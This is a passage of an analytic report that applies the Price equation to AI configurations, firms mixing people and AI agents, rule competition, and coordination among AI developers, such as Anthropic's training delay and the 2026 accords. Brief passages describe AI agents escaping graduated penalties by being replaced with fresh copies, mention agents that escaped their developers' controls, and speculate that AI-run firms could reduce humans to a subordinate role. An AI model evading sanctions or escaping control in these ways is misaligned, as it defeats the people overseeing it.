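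However, a model's labels, such as its licence, are a poor guide to its behaviour, because either can differ from its parent's when the other does not. The rate of change matters for Ely and Szentes's result, because their mutant needs faithful copies to spread. If developers reset h in 15% of its copies in each generation, as often as they change licences, its growth factor would fall from 1.005 to 0.85, and it would die out. If fine-tuning did not change h, the mutant would spread as before. To find out which case holds, researchers would need to test models' behaviour along the branches of a family tree.

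### Could an owner and an AI become one unit?

So far, owners and AI configurations have been separate candidates for the unit of selection, but the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that they could merge. In a "transition in individuality", things that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce as one, as when a bacterium began living inside another cell and its descendants became mitochondria. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that a simple rule could start such a transition. Every person would carry an AI device, and whenever they had a child, the device's contents would be copied to a new device for the child. Person and device would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits together.

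An experiment with bacteria shows how an outside rule can make a mixture a unit of selection. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria of the same strain, so that each mixture looked yellow. Every two days, they discarded half of the mixtures and used each survivor to start two new ones. Green cells grew slightly faster, and when the researchers chose survivors at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest mixtures, both colours persisted, because this selection between wells favoured an even mix and counteracted the selection for green within each well.

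How an AI configuration spreads depends on how it is inherited. Suppose families that use a certain assistant have 10% fewer children than others. If parents pass it only to their children, its success is tied to the family's, and its share shrinks by about a tenth per generation while it is rare. If every ten families who use it also persuade two others to adopt it, its growth factor is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so it spreads even though it harms the families that use it.

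Today's assistants spread mostly through downloads, and suppliers update them for everyone at once. If updates replaced a tenth of what makes a family's assistant distinctive each year, only 7% would be left after 25 years, when the next generation might inherit it. Selection on families together with their assistants would then have almost no inherited differences between assistants to act on. Even if a child's device is obedient, somebody has to choose whose instructions it will follow. Rainey worries that a state or a religious group could use the copying to steer people's behaviour.

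Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) adds a version that would not have to wait for children to be born. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily leave offspring that resemble them. If a portable AI system stored all of a firm's routines, knowledge and decision-making methods, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. The result would be a descendant firm, and markets would favour the kinds of firm that left the most descendants like themselves. This would be multilevel selection 2, in which a group's fitness is measured by the number of successor groups it leaves.

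Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. In the merger that produced complex cells, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under its control. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the position of the mitochondria, because starting a merger doesn't guarantee a partner control of the result. The account is explicitly speculative and identifies no existing firm of this kind. A test would have to show whether copied firms resemble their parent firms more than other firms in the same trade, and whether that resemblance affects how often they are copied in turn.

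## Firms of people and AI agents: Harré's extended Price equation

Rainey's AI-run firms are hypothetical, but many companies already divide their work between people and AI agents. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, writes a multilevel Price equation for such companies. Harré, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, wants to know how a firm can get both kinds of worker to serve its goals instead of their own. The trait is performance, meaning how well a worker does the job, and fitness is how much the worker's role in the organisation grows. With h for humans and a for AI agents, the equation in the notation used so far is

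**WΔZ = Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ) + E[Covₕ(w, z)] + E[Covₐ(w, z)] + E[Cov(wₕ, zₐ)] + E[Cov(wₐ, zₕ)]**

| Term | When it is positive |
|---|---|
| Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ) | Firms that perform better grow faster |
| E[Covₕ(w, z)] | Within firms, people who perform better get ahead |
| E[Covₐ(w, z)] | Within firms, AI agents that perform better get more use |
| E[Cov(wₕ, zₐ)] | People who get ahead work with better AI agents |
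| E[Cov(wₐ, zₕ)] | AI agents that get more use work with better people |

The last two, the cross-terms, pair the fitness of one kind of worker with the performance of the other. Harré expects them to be positive where firms give their best people the best tools and negative where they use good AI to support weak staff.

### What counts as success for an AI agent

In an appendix, Harré measures an AI agent's fitness by how often the firm uses it, how many people adopt it, and how much computing power, maintenance and updating it receives. Its performance includes accuracy, speed, consistency and users' satisfaction. A person's fitness includes promotions, pay rises and control over budgets. Fitness may not match performance, for instance when a firm limits its use of a very capable agent over safety concerns.

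The equation can't yet add up the items on these lists, because promotions and computing power have no common total that members could each have a share of. Updates are also an awkward measure of fitness because they change how an agent performs, so their effect belongs in the transmission term. Harré also counts evaluation scores toward people's fitness, which would make fitness and performance correlate by construction.

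The amount of work each member handles avoids these problems, because people and AI agents can both have a share of it.

### A test with two people and two AI agents

The following test of Harré's equation is new here. A firm's people and its AI agents are two groups inside the firm, so we can split the firm's covariance once more, into parts within and between these groups. If people do a share q of the work, the result is

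**Cov(w, z) = q Covₕ(w, z) + (1 − q) Covₐ(w, z) + q(1 − q)(Wₕ − Wₐ)(Zₕ − Zₐ)**

where Wₕ and Zₕ are the averages for the firm's people and Wₐ and Zₐ those for its AI agents. The last part measures competition between the two kinds. It is zero only if people and AI agents grow at the same rate or perform equally well on average.

Suppose two people and two AI agents process insurance claims. The trait is the proportion of claims that each decides correctly, and it doesn't change for any of them.

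| | Accuracy z | Claims per week at start | Claims per week at end | Fitness w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 95% | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Person 2 | 85% | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| AI agent 1 | 80% | 100 | 180 | 1.8 |
| AI agent 2 | 70% | 100 | 140 | 1.4 |
| Together | 82.5% at start, 80.8% at end | 400 | 480 | 1.2 |

Within each kind, the more accurate member did better. The firm as a whole still became less accurate, because work moved from people to AI agents that make more mistakes.

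The cross-terms in Harré's equation pair a firm's people with its AI agents. For each pair, the appendix multiplies the person's fitness, minus the average for the firm's people, by the agent's performance, minus the average for the firm's agents. The first cross-term is the average of these products, with more weight on pairs that work together more. The other cross-term uses the agent's fitness and the person's performance instead. If every person works equally with every agent, the positive and negative products cancel and both cross-terms are zero.

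| | Exact equation | Harré, all work together equally | Harré, better person with better agent | Harré, better person with worse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among people | +0.005 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Among AI agents | +0.005 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Between the two kinds | −0.03 | none | none | none |
| Cross-terms | none | 0 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Sum | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 | 0 |

The exact sum, divided by the average growth of 1.2, gives the actual fall of 1.7 percentage points. Harré's version gives a rise of the same size if everyone works together equally, and no pattern of collaboration can bring its sum below zero. Part of the error comes from adding the covariances for people and AI agents without weighting them by each group's share of the work, but with those weights the sum would still be +0.01. The larger problem is that the equation has no term for the shift of work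 between people and AI agents. Measuring the cross-terms from the whole firm's average would not fix this, because each would then be +0.03, while the missing part is −0.03.

The cross-terms don't belong in the sum because a member affects the firm's average only through its own growth and performance. If a good AI agent helps Person 1 handle more claims, that help is already counted in Person 1's fitness. One could measure it by extending contextual analysis to include the partner's performance in the regression. The cross-terms are still useful for describing who works with whom.

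Harré's equation also leaves out change in the members, although the paper describes AI agents learning within milliseconds, people learning over days or weeks, and rules changing over months or years. If an update had made both AI agents 3 percentage points more accurate by the end of the period, the transmission term would have been +0.024, and the firm's accuracy would have risen from 82.5% to 82.8%.

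### People and AI agents as separate classes

In the example, AI agents may have gained work because they are cheap, not because firms prefer inaccurate workers. The −0.03 would then be a class effect, which Gardner's method removes. When a population has several classes, such as males and females, Gardner takes the covariance within each class and weights it by how much the class is expected to contribute to the distant future, so differences between classes drop out. If people and AI agents had equal weights, selection on accuracy would be +0.01, even though the firm became less accurate.

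Apart from the weights, this is close to Harré's terms for people and AI agents, but it does not account for the whole change in the average. An AI developer who wants to know whether accuracy is an advantage needs the +0.01. A customer whose claim the firm may wrongly reject cares about the −0.02. Anyone asking whether people are losing their place in the economy needs the part between the kinds, because it contains the change they are asking about.

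Gardner also doubts that the total success of a mixed group is always meaningful. Some wasps lay one male and one female egg in the same caterpillar, where the two siblings compete for food. They clearly form a group, but it may be impossible to combine their successes into a single fitness. A firm that replaces a clerk with two AI agents poses a similar problem, because whether it has grown depends on how many agents count as one clerk.

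Two methods that biologists use for mixed populations would suit such firms better. *Competition limits adaptation and productivity in a photosynthetic alga at elevated CO2* splits the change in a community of algae into changes in physiology, evolution within strains and competition between strains. If people and AI agents took the place of strains, the three parts would be individual learning, selection within each kind and the shift of work between the two kinds. *Host–parasite coevolution* uses a separate Price equation for each species and treats changes in the other species as changes in its environment. An equation for people alone could show how much of a change in their prospects came from better AI.

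### Penalties that grow with each offence

Harré's proposals for making people and AI agents cooperate come from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. She found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear boundaries, monitoring, a say for those affected, and graduated sanctions, which are mild for a first offence and heavier for later ones.

Harré uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show how graduated sanctions work. In this game, each of two players either cooperates or defects. The table gives a player's years in jail, where k is the number of times that player has defected before and λ sets the severity of the penalty.

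| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | 3 |
| Player defects | 0 + λk | 2 + λk |

Without a penalty, defecting saves a year whatever the other player does, so both players defect and serve two years each, when they could have served one. Once the penalty, λk, exceeds one year, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. If λ is 0.4, the first defection carries no penalty, the second adds 0.4 years and the third adds 0.8. The fourth would add 1.2 years, which is more than defecting saves. If time in jail stands for lost growth, the penalty changes the sign of within-group selection, which now favours those who cooperate.

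Harré expects players who look ahead, and AI systems in particular, to avoid even the early defections so that they don't build up a record. The payoffs in the table don't support this. A record harms a player only if they defect again, so against a partner whose behaviour is fixed, even a far-sighted player does best to defect three times, saving a total of 1.8 years, and then cooperate from then on. Harré also suggests letting old offences fade, to forgive occasional lapses. But if a record cleared after ten rounds of good behaviour, a patient player could defect without penalty in every eleventh round. A far-sighted player would do better to cooperate from the start if partners responded to a defection by refusing to cooperate.

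AI agents could escape the penalty more easily than people, because a new copy begins with k = 0. With λ = 0.4, a firm that replaced its agent after every third defection would never face a penalty above 0.8. The count therefore has to follow the AI configuration or its owner. If the agent is obedient, it defects because its owner wants it to, so a penalty works only if it affects the owner.

### Competition between sets of rules

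Monitoring and punishing offenders costs money, so a firm may prefer rules that its members enforce themselves. Under tit-for-tat, for example, each player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Harré lets such sets of rules compete. If a share rⱼ of firms uses rule set j, that share changes at the rate

**rⱼ(Vⱼ − V)**

where Vⱼ is the fitness of the rule set and V is the average fitness of all rule sets. Biologists call this the replicator equation, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes its mathematical similarity to the Price equation. In fact, rⱼ(Vⱼ − V) is the covariance of fitness with a trait that is 1 for firms using rule set j and 0 for the rest.

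Harré defines the fitness of a rule set as

Vⱼ = α × (people's average payoff) + β × (AI agents' average payoff) + γ × (covariance of the two) − cⱼ

The cost cⱼ covers monitoring, enforcement, coordination and updating the rules. The covariance is meant to measure how well people and AI agents complement each other. But if it uses the same pairing as the cross-terms, it is zero whenever everyone works equally with everyone else.

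An invented example shows what the cost does:

| Rule set | Benefit | Cost | Fitness V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Central sanctions | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If a third of firms start with no rules, a third with tit-for-tat and a third with central sanctions, the average fitness is 2.4, so both tit-for-tat and central sanctions gain ground. As firms without rules disappear, the average rises past 2.5 and central sanctions begin to decline. Tit-for-tat eventually takes over, despite its smaller benefit. If AI made monitoring cheaper and cut the cost of central sanctions to 0.2, their fitness would be 2.8 and they would take over instead.

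Harré hopes that competition will spread rules that keep AI systems aligned with human values, provided that such rules make organisations fitter. This condition is easier to meet when a firm depends heavily on its staff, because α is then large and rules that make its people worse off also hold back the firm. Where AI agents do nearly everything, α may be close to zero, and a rule set can spread while the firm's people do badly under it. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument in other terms. Harré does not estimate α or β.

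### Evidence from trading firms, Amazon, ICANN and lobster fishing

Harré illustrates the theory with four cases but doesn't estimate any term of the equation for them. In algorithmic trading, exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply, and firms limit how much their programs can hold. Harré compares these limits to graduated sanctions and reports that firms with transparent oversight have fewer "flash crashes", or sudden collapses in prices. In support, Harré quotes a proposal to regulate the largest high-frequency traders more closely, but the quoted passage doesn't compare firms.

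The Amazon case concerns software that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. According to Harré, absences, accidents and protests followed, and the company eventually abandoned the system. Harré cites, among other sources, a 2019 report in The Verge. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* describes that report as covering a different system, which tracks productivity and automatically generates warnings and dismissals. About 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore site lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year.

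ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, strengthened its accountability rules when the United States government gave up its oversight role in 2016. ICANN has no population of rivals, so there is no between-group term to measure. Amazon also changed its rules and stayed in business. Changes like these count as transmission if the units in the Price equation are organisations, and as selection if the units are rule sets.

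Maine lobster fishing involves no AI, but it has many competing groups. "Harbor gangs" of roughly 8 to 50 boats defend unofficial territories, sometimes by cutting intruders' traps loose. Harré argues that gangs that cooperate and conserve lobsters catch more in the long run, so competition favours their rules. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, examined the history of each practice and found that competition between gangs explains only some of them. Defending territory is risky for the individual and benefits the gang, which fits selection between gangs. The holes in traps that let small lobsters escape, by contrast, spread because they saved each fisherman time, and some fishermen had kept the idea secret. A limit on the size of lobsters that could be sold became law only in 1933, during a crisis in which nearly a third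 of the state's lobstermen left the industry.

The level at which the number of traps was limited changed over time. After the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on a limit, four close-knit island gangs set their own in the 1970s. A 1995 law then divided the coast into seven zones with elected councils, and within three years every zone had a limit. Waring and Acheson conclude that solutions tend to arise at the level where the problem occurs. They rely on historical evidence and do not calculate Price terms. They also note that gangs rarely die out or multiply but do learn from one another. If gangs are the units, much of this change would therefore also count as transmission.

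Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, measured competition between rules in about 14,000 online communities, each a server for the video game Minecraft, from 2014 to 2016. Server administrators install small programs that enforce rules, for example by protecting players' property. The trait was the share of a community's rules that belonged to a given type, and fitness was growth in membership. Selection favoured rules that gave administrators more control and rules for passing information to players. The study found no clear selection for or against rules on trade or on communication between players. But factors unrelated to growth, such as habit or blind imitation, pushed down the share of administrative rules.

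Zhong and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, since a growing community may need more administration. They also excluded about 70,000 servers that lasted less than a month, which removed many of the failures through which selection would act. They assumed that changes in a community's rules are unrelated to its growth, which removes the cross term that Kehrig and Vincent found so important in American factories. A firm with people and AI agents could avoid that assumption by recording who handled each task, how well, and under which rules, before and after every change.

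## Coalitions and states: war, treaties and agreements among AI developers

States, like online communities, differ in their rules, but for most of recorded history they competed by conquest. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to studying history with mathematical models, argues that this competition made large-scale cooperation possible. Ten thousand years ago, people lived in small groups where everyone knew each other, and now nearly everyone lives in a state made up mostly of strangers. A state needs tax collectors, courts, written records and shared rituals to hold together. All of these take money or effort, and people who don't contribute still benefit. In Turchin's account, these institutions survived because societies without them lost wars to societies that had them.

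### War as selection between societies

In *Ultrasociety* (2015), Turchin uses the Price equation to state when cooperation spreads:

**variation between groups / variation within groups > selection within groups / selection between groups**

In the symbols of the coalition example, the left side is r/(1 − r) and the right side is c/(b − c), so the condition is equivalent to b × r > c. If a tenth of the variation lies between groups, selection between groups has to be more than nine times as strong as selection within them. War can make it that strong, because a society's survival then depends on how well its members cooperate.

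Some wars put much more pressure on institutions than others. Isegoria's *War Forges Civilization*, a blog post that reproduces Turchin's explanation, says that this pressure depends on a high chance that the losing group disappears, not on the number of people killed. People who lose a battle on open plains have nowhere to go, but in the mountains they can retreat and keep their way of life, so war there puts little pressure on institutions.

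Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, tested the argument by simulating Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They divided the land into squares 100 km across, and at the start every square with farming is a separate state. A square can have or lack each of several cooperative institutions, which it loses more easily than it gains because they are costly. The simulation then repeats four steps:

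1. States attack neighbouring squares. Large states with many cooperative institutions usually win, though mountains help the defender.
2. The winner annexes the square and may replace its institutions with its own. Better military technology makes this more likely, and mountains make it less likely.
3. Military technology spreads from square to square, starting at the edge of the Eurasian steppe, where warfare with horses began.
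4. States may break up. The risk rises with a state's size and falls with the number of its institutions.

Turchin and colleagues compared their simulation's results with historical records of where and when states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres existed. The simulation explained 65% of the variance, but only 16% when they left out the spread of military technology.

The Price equation may explain why that variable matters so much, although this application of it is new here. If we count states, each weighted by its land, the winner of a conquest grows, and that growth belongs in the selection term. But if the conquered people keep their old institutions, the winner's average falls and the transmission term cancels the gain, as it did when firm A hired B's less trusting workers. Conquest spreads the winner's institutions only if the winner imposes them, and in the simulation military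 technology makes this likely. If we count squares of land instead, no square grows or disappears, so the whole change is transmission.

The good fit is limited evidence because the simulation starts with the real geography of horse warfare, which already contains part of the historical pattern. Trade or government by mounted messenger would also have spread with the horse, so a simulation built on either might produce a similar map.

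### How much nations differ in culture and in genes

Turchin's condition depends on how much of the variation lies between groups. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated this for pairs of neighbouring countries in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (2009). They measured cultural variation using answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about topics such as religion, family and politics. On average, about 8% of the cultural variation lay between the two countries in a pair, compared with about 0.5% of the genetic variation by the same measure.

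These fractions can stand in for r. With an r of 0.08, a form of cooperation spreads if its benefit to the group is more than 12.5 times its cost to the individual. With an r of 0.005, the benefit must be more than 200 times the cost. Selection between nations is therefore far more plausible for customs and institutions than for genes.

Migration helps explain the gap. If two countries of equal size exchange 5% of their people every generation, the genetic difference between them shrinks by a tenth each time, and after ten generations about a third of it is left. The cultural difference need not shrink at all if the migrants' children adopt the customs of their new country.

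A high r makes selection between nations possible but doesn't show that it happened. The 8% is also an average over many questions. Selection would act on particular customs, such as willingness to pay taxes or to fight, and these may vary more or less than the average. The answers also come from modern countries, which have national schools and broadcasters and may differ from their neighbours in ways that Bronze Age states did not.

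If norms of cooperation evolved through competition between cultural groups, people should be more willing to cooperate with outsiders whose culture resembles their own. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, found this pattern when they questioned 759 people from nine clans in four herding peoples of Kenya (the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana). But the cultural similarity could also have resulted from cooperation, since groups that trade and marry with one another may grow alike.

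### Farming, peacemaking and the Seshat database

Turchin once defended the thesis in a public debate, which *Is War Creative* describes. The opposing side held that war was an unfortunate side effect of growing complexity, and that other evolutionary mechanisms had produced large states. Richerson, who co-wrote the comparison of cultures and genes, raises a milder objection in a comment on Turchin's blog post *Can Math Explain History*. He says that peacemakers do as much of the creative work as warriors, because they invent the institutions that enlarge the area at peace, such as the great religions of the first millennium BCE. Richerson's view is partly compatible with Turchin's, since peacemakers may invent an institution and war may then determine how far it spreads.

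Turchin and others built Seshat, a database of the size, government, religion and weapons of hundreds of past societies, to test such theories against one another. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare 17 possible causes, alone and in more than 100,000 combinations. The best combination included more productive farming and new military technologies, above all iron weapons and cavalry. This supports Turchin's emphasis on war but gives farming a larger role than the simulation did, where farming only determined which squares could have states.

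Large states might also have developed better weapons because they were large, which would reverse cause and effect. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) looked for this in *Rise of the war machines* and found little sign of it. World population, contact between regions and a few key inventions such as ironworking and riding predicted advances in military technology, but the size and sophistication of individual states did not.

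Much of this research relies on a single database, Seshat. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical work on history, six of the eight quantitative studies on the growth of social complexity use it. Their results can depend on how researchers handle missing data. In 2021, members of the Seshat project retracted a paper in *Nature* on belief in moralizing gods after critics showed that its conclusion depended on treating missing records as evidence that the belief was absent. They later published a revised analysis.

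Competition did not push every society toward greater size. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that many societies shrank because they failed to develop institutions for governing larger areas, and that some went through several cycles of expansion and collapse. Increases were still more common than decreases. The pattern is consistent with a costly trait that decays without competition, but also with institutions being hard to invent.

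### Stronger states and the people in them

Selection between states favours whatever helps a state survive and grow, whether or not it is good for the state's citizens. Suppose two states have 100 equally productive provinces each. State A takes 40% of its people's output for its army and officials, and state B takes 20%. A conquers 30 of B's provinces and taxes them at its own rate. The average share taken rises from 30% to 33%, entirely through selection between states. People now contribute more to a common purpose, so cooperation has increased in Turchin's sense. But they keep 67% of what they produce instead of 70%, so they are worse off unless conquest raises output by about 4.5%, for example by ending border raids.

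Turchin, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Cultural Multilevel Selection*, describes how competition between states can improve conditions inside them. Rulers would like absolute power, nobles would rather oppress commoners than pay the ruler, and commoners don't want to pay taxes or serve in wars. Intense competition with other states forces all three groups to cooperate, and commoners benefit to the extent that rulers need their taxes and service. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* offers a less hopeful comparison, between human grain farming and the fungus farming of ants and termites. It suggests that in both cases a new whole emerged and the individual's standing within it changed fundamentally.

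One reason rulers look after their citizens is that they need them to fight and pay for the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rulers will lose this reason if AI systems can do both. Even then, competition between states may continue to reward coordination.

### AI developers as members of competing countries

Countries compete with each other through their AI developers, which also compete with each other at home. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Nobody seems to have applied the Price equation to such proposals before this report.

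Suppose two American developers, A and B, each have 40 units of computing capacity and a Chinese developer, C, has 20. A developer that builds as fast as it can doubles its capacity in a year. A restrained developer, which takes time to secure and test its models, increases its capacity by a factor of 1.8. The trait is restraint, which is 1 for restrained developers and 0 for the others.

| Who practises restraint | Between-country term | Within-country term | Restrained share of capacity |
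|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −0.008 | −0.040 | 40% → 37.5% |
| A and B | −0.032 | 0 | 80% → 78.3% |
| A and B, while chip controls cut C's growth factor to 1.7 | +0.016 | 0 | 80% → 80.9% |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 100% → 100% |

If A slows down alone, it loses ground mainly to B. If A and B, the two American firms, both slow down, neither gains on the other, but both lose ground to C. Chip controls can reverse C's gain, and under a worldwide agreement no developer would gain from the others' restraint.

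The benefit of restraint doesn't appear in the table. If A's caution makes a disaster less likely, B and C are safer too. A benefit that raises everyone's growth equally leaves both terms unchanged, however large it is. In the economy of eight owners, restraint could spread because the repairs helped only the coalition that made them. An agreement on AI safety would need a benefit limited to its members, such as customers or contracts. Otherwise, it would have to cover everyone or hold back those outside it.

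### Anthropic's training delay

In the clearest case of one developer slowing down, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Its head, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary.

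Anthropic's shareholders bear the cost, and its customers get the next model later. Everyone, including Anthropic's rivals, benefits from a better-aligned model, but Anthropic keeps part of the benefit of better security because it owns the weights. Investors didn't seem to expect a large loss. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the company announced several other measures in the same essay.

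The six-week delay binds no other company, so by itself it only shifts growth to rivals in America and abroad. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect on the world as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, since other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this effect. Both assessments can be right, because a company may lose ground to its rivals without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous system.

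Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. This may matter more than the training delay because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if the practice continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that began the series.

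Amodei's case for acting alone rests on transmission, in the Price equation's sense. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the example, B could make up for A's loss by turning only 6% of its capacity over to restraint by the end of the year, which would keep the restrained share at 40%.

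Rivals can copy a developer's speed as well as its caution. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads others to race, and that even the safety practices they copy are inadequate. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that a company has more influence on others' safety practices when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field.

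In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader explains why a worried developer might still refuse to stop. The developer might think things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but a 60% chance if a rival does, so stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But every developer who believes it is the most careful can use this reasoning. Another reader asks whether the delay is real or just a normal gap between training runs, during which the company can use its computers for later stages of training. Anthropic's outside evaluators have roughly the same access as employees, so they are better placed to check this than the public.

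### The White House accord and the Paris Call

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. On December 3, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

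Each signer pays for its own auditors and safety staff, and the public benefits when they prevent accidents. Because the main American rivals all signed, none of them gains much on the others by going without auditors. But the accord doesn't limit how fast they train or release models, so it leaves most of their competition unchanged. It also shifts little growth to non-signers, because audits cost little compared with data centres. Nvidia's position differs from the others' because it sells chips to AI developers and earns more when they all build faster.

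Basu notes that the text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Companies that expect a law to follow have a reason to keep their promises now. Trump's adviser David Sacks already treated the accord as a success, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

A different group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the group consisted of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

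Signers pay for testing and face the embarrassment of reporting their own accidents. The alerts could help them in return, because a company that learns how a rival's agents escaped can fix the same weakness in its own systems. If only signers receive the alerts, this benefit stays within the group and could help it grow. If Google and Meta can read them too, they get the warnings without having to report their own accidents. In the terms of the table, OpenAI and Anthropic would then be in A's position and Google in B's. The signers would lose little, however, because they promise to test only "where appropriate" and each company decides for itself what is appropriate.

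### The lawsuit over slowing down

Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree on anything stronger. On September 18, 2026, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. No court had ruled on the claim by early December.

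The lawsuit draws attention to how a slowdown would affect customers as well as companies. Subscribers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for them, because rivals would have less reason to undercut one another. The companies might profit from spending less on the race. Everyone, including subscribers, would benefit from greater safety. Competition law deals mainly with the delay and the possible higher prices. An agreement that reduces the within-country term to zero, as in the second row of the table, is hard to distinguish from one in which rivals stop competing.

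In the September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks on safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

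A law that applied to every developer would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same rule don't need to agree with one another. Amodei proposes that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. In the table, this would move the American developers from the first row to the second without any contact between A and B, but competition from C would remain.

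### What a slowdown in one country can achieve

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If China's developers kept their pace, American developers could slow down alone for about that long before falling behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they had to. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

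Both would support holding China back, the case in the third row of the table. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking cooperation on safety. Controls can let American developers slow down without losing their lead, but those developers may instead use the lead to grow faster. Controls also give China a reason to build its own chips, which would make the controls less effective in later periods.

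Rivalry between the United States and China may encourage cooperation within each country, as Turchin's theory predicts. But it would favour cooperation that makes the country more powerful, and a government that fears losing may prefer its developers to share computing power rather than take time over safety. The two governments have taken one small step toward an agreement that covers both countries. Amodei welcomes White House plans for a hotline through which they would report AI incidents to each other. The hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI.
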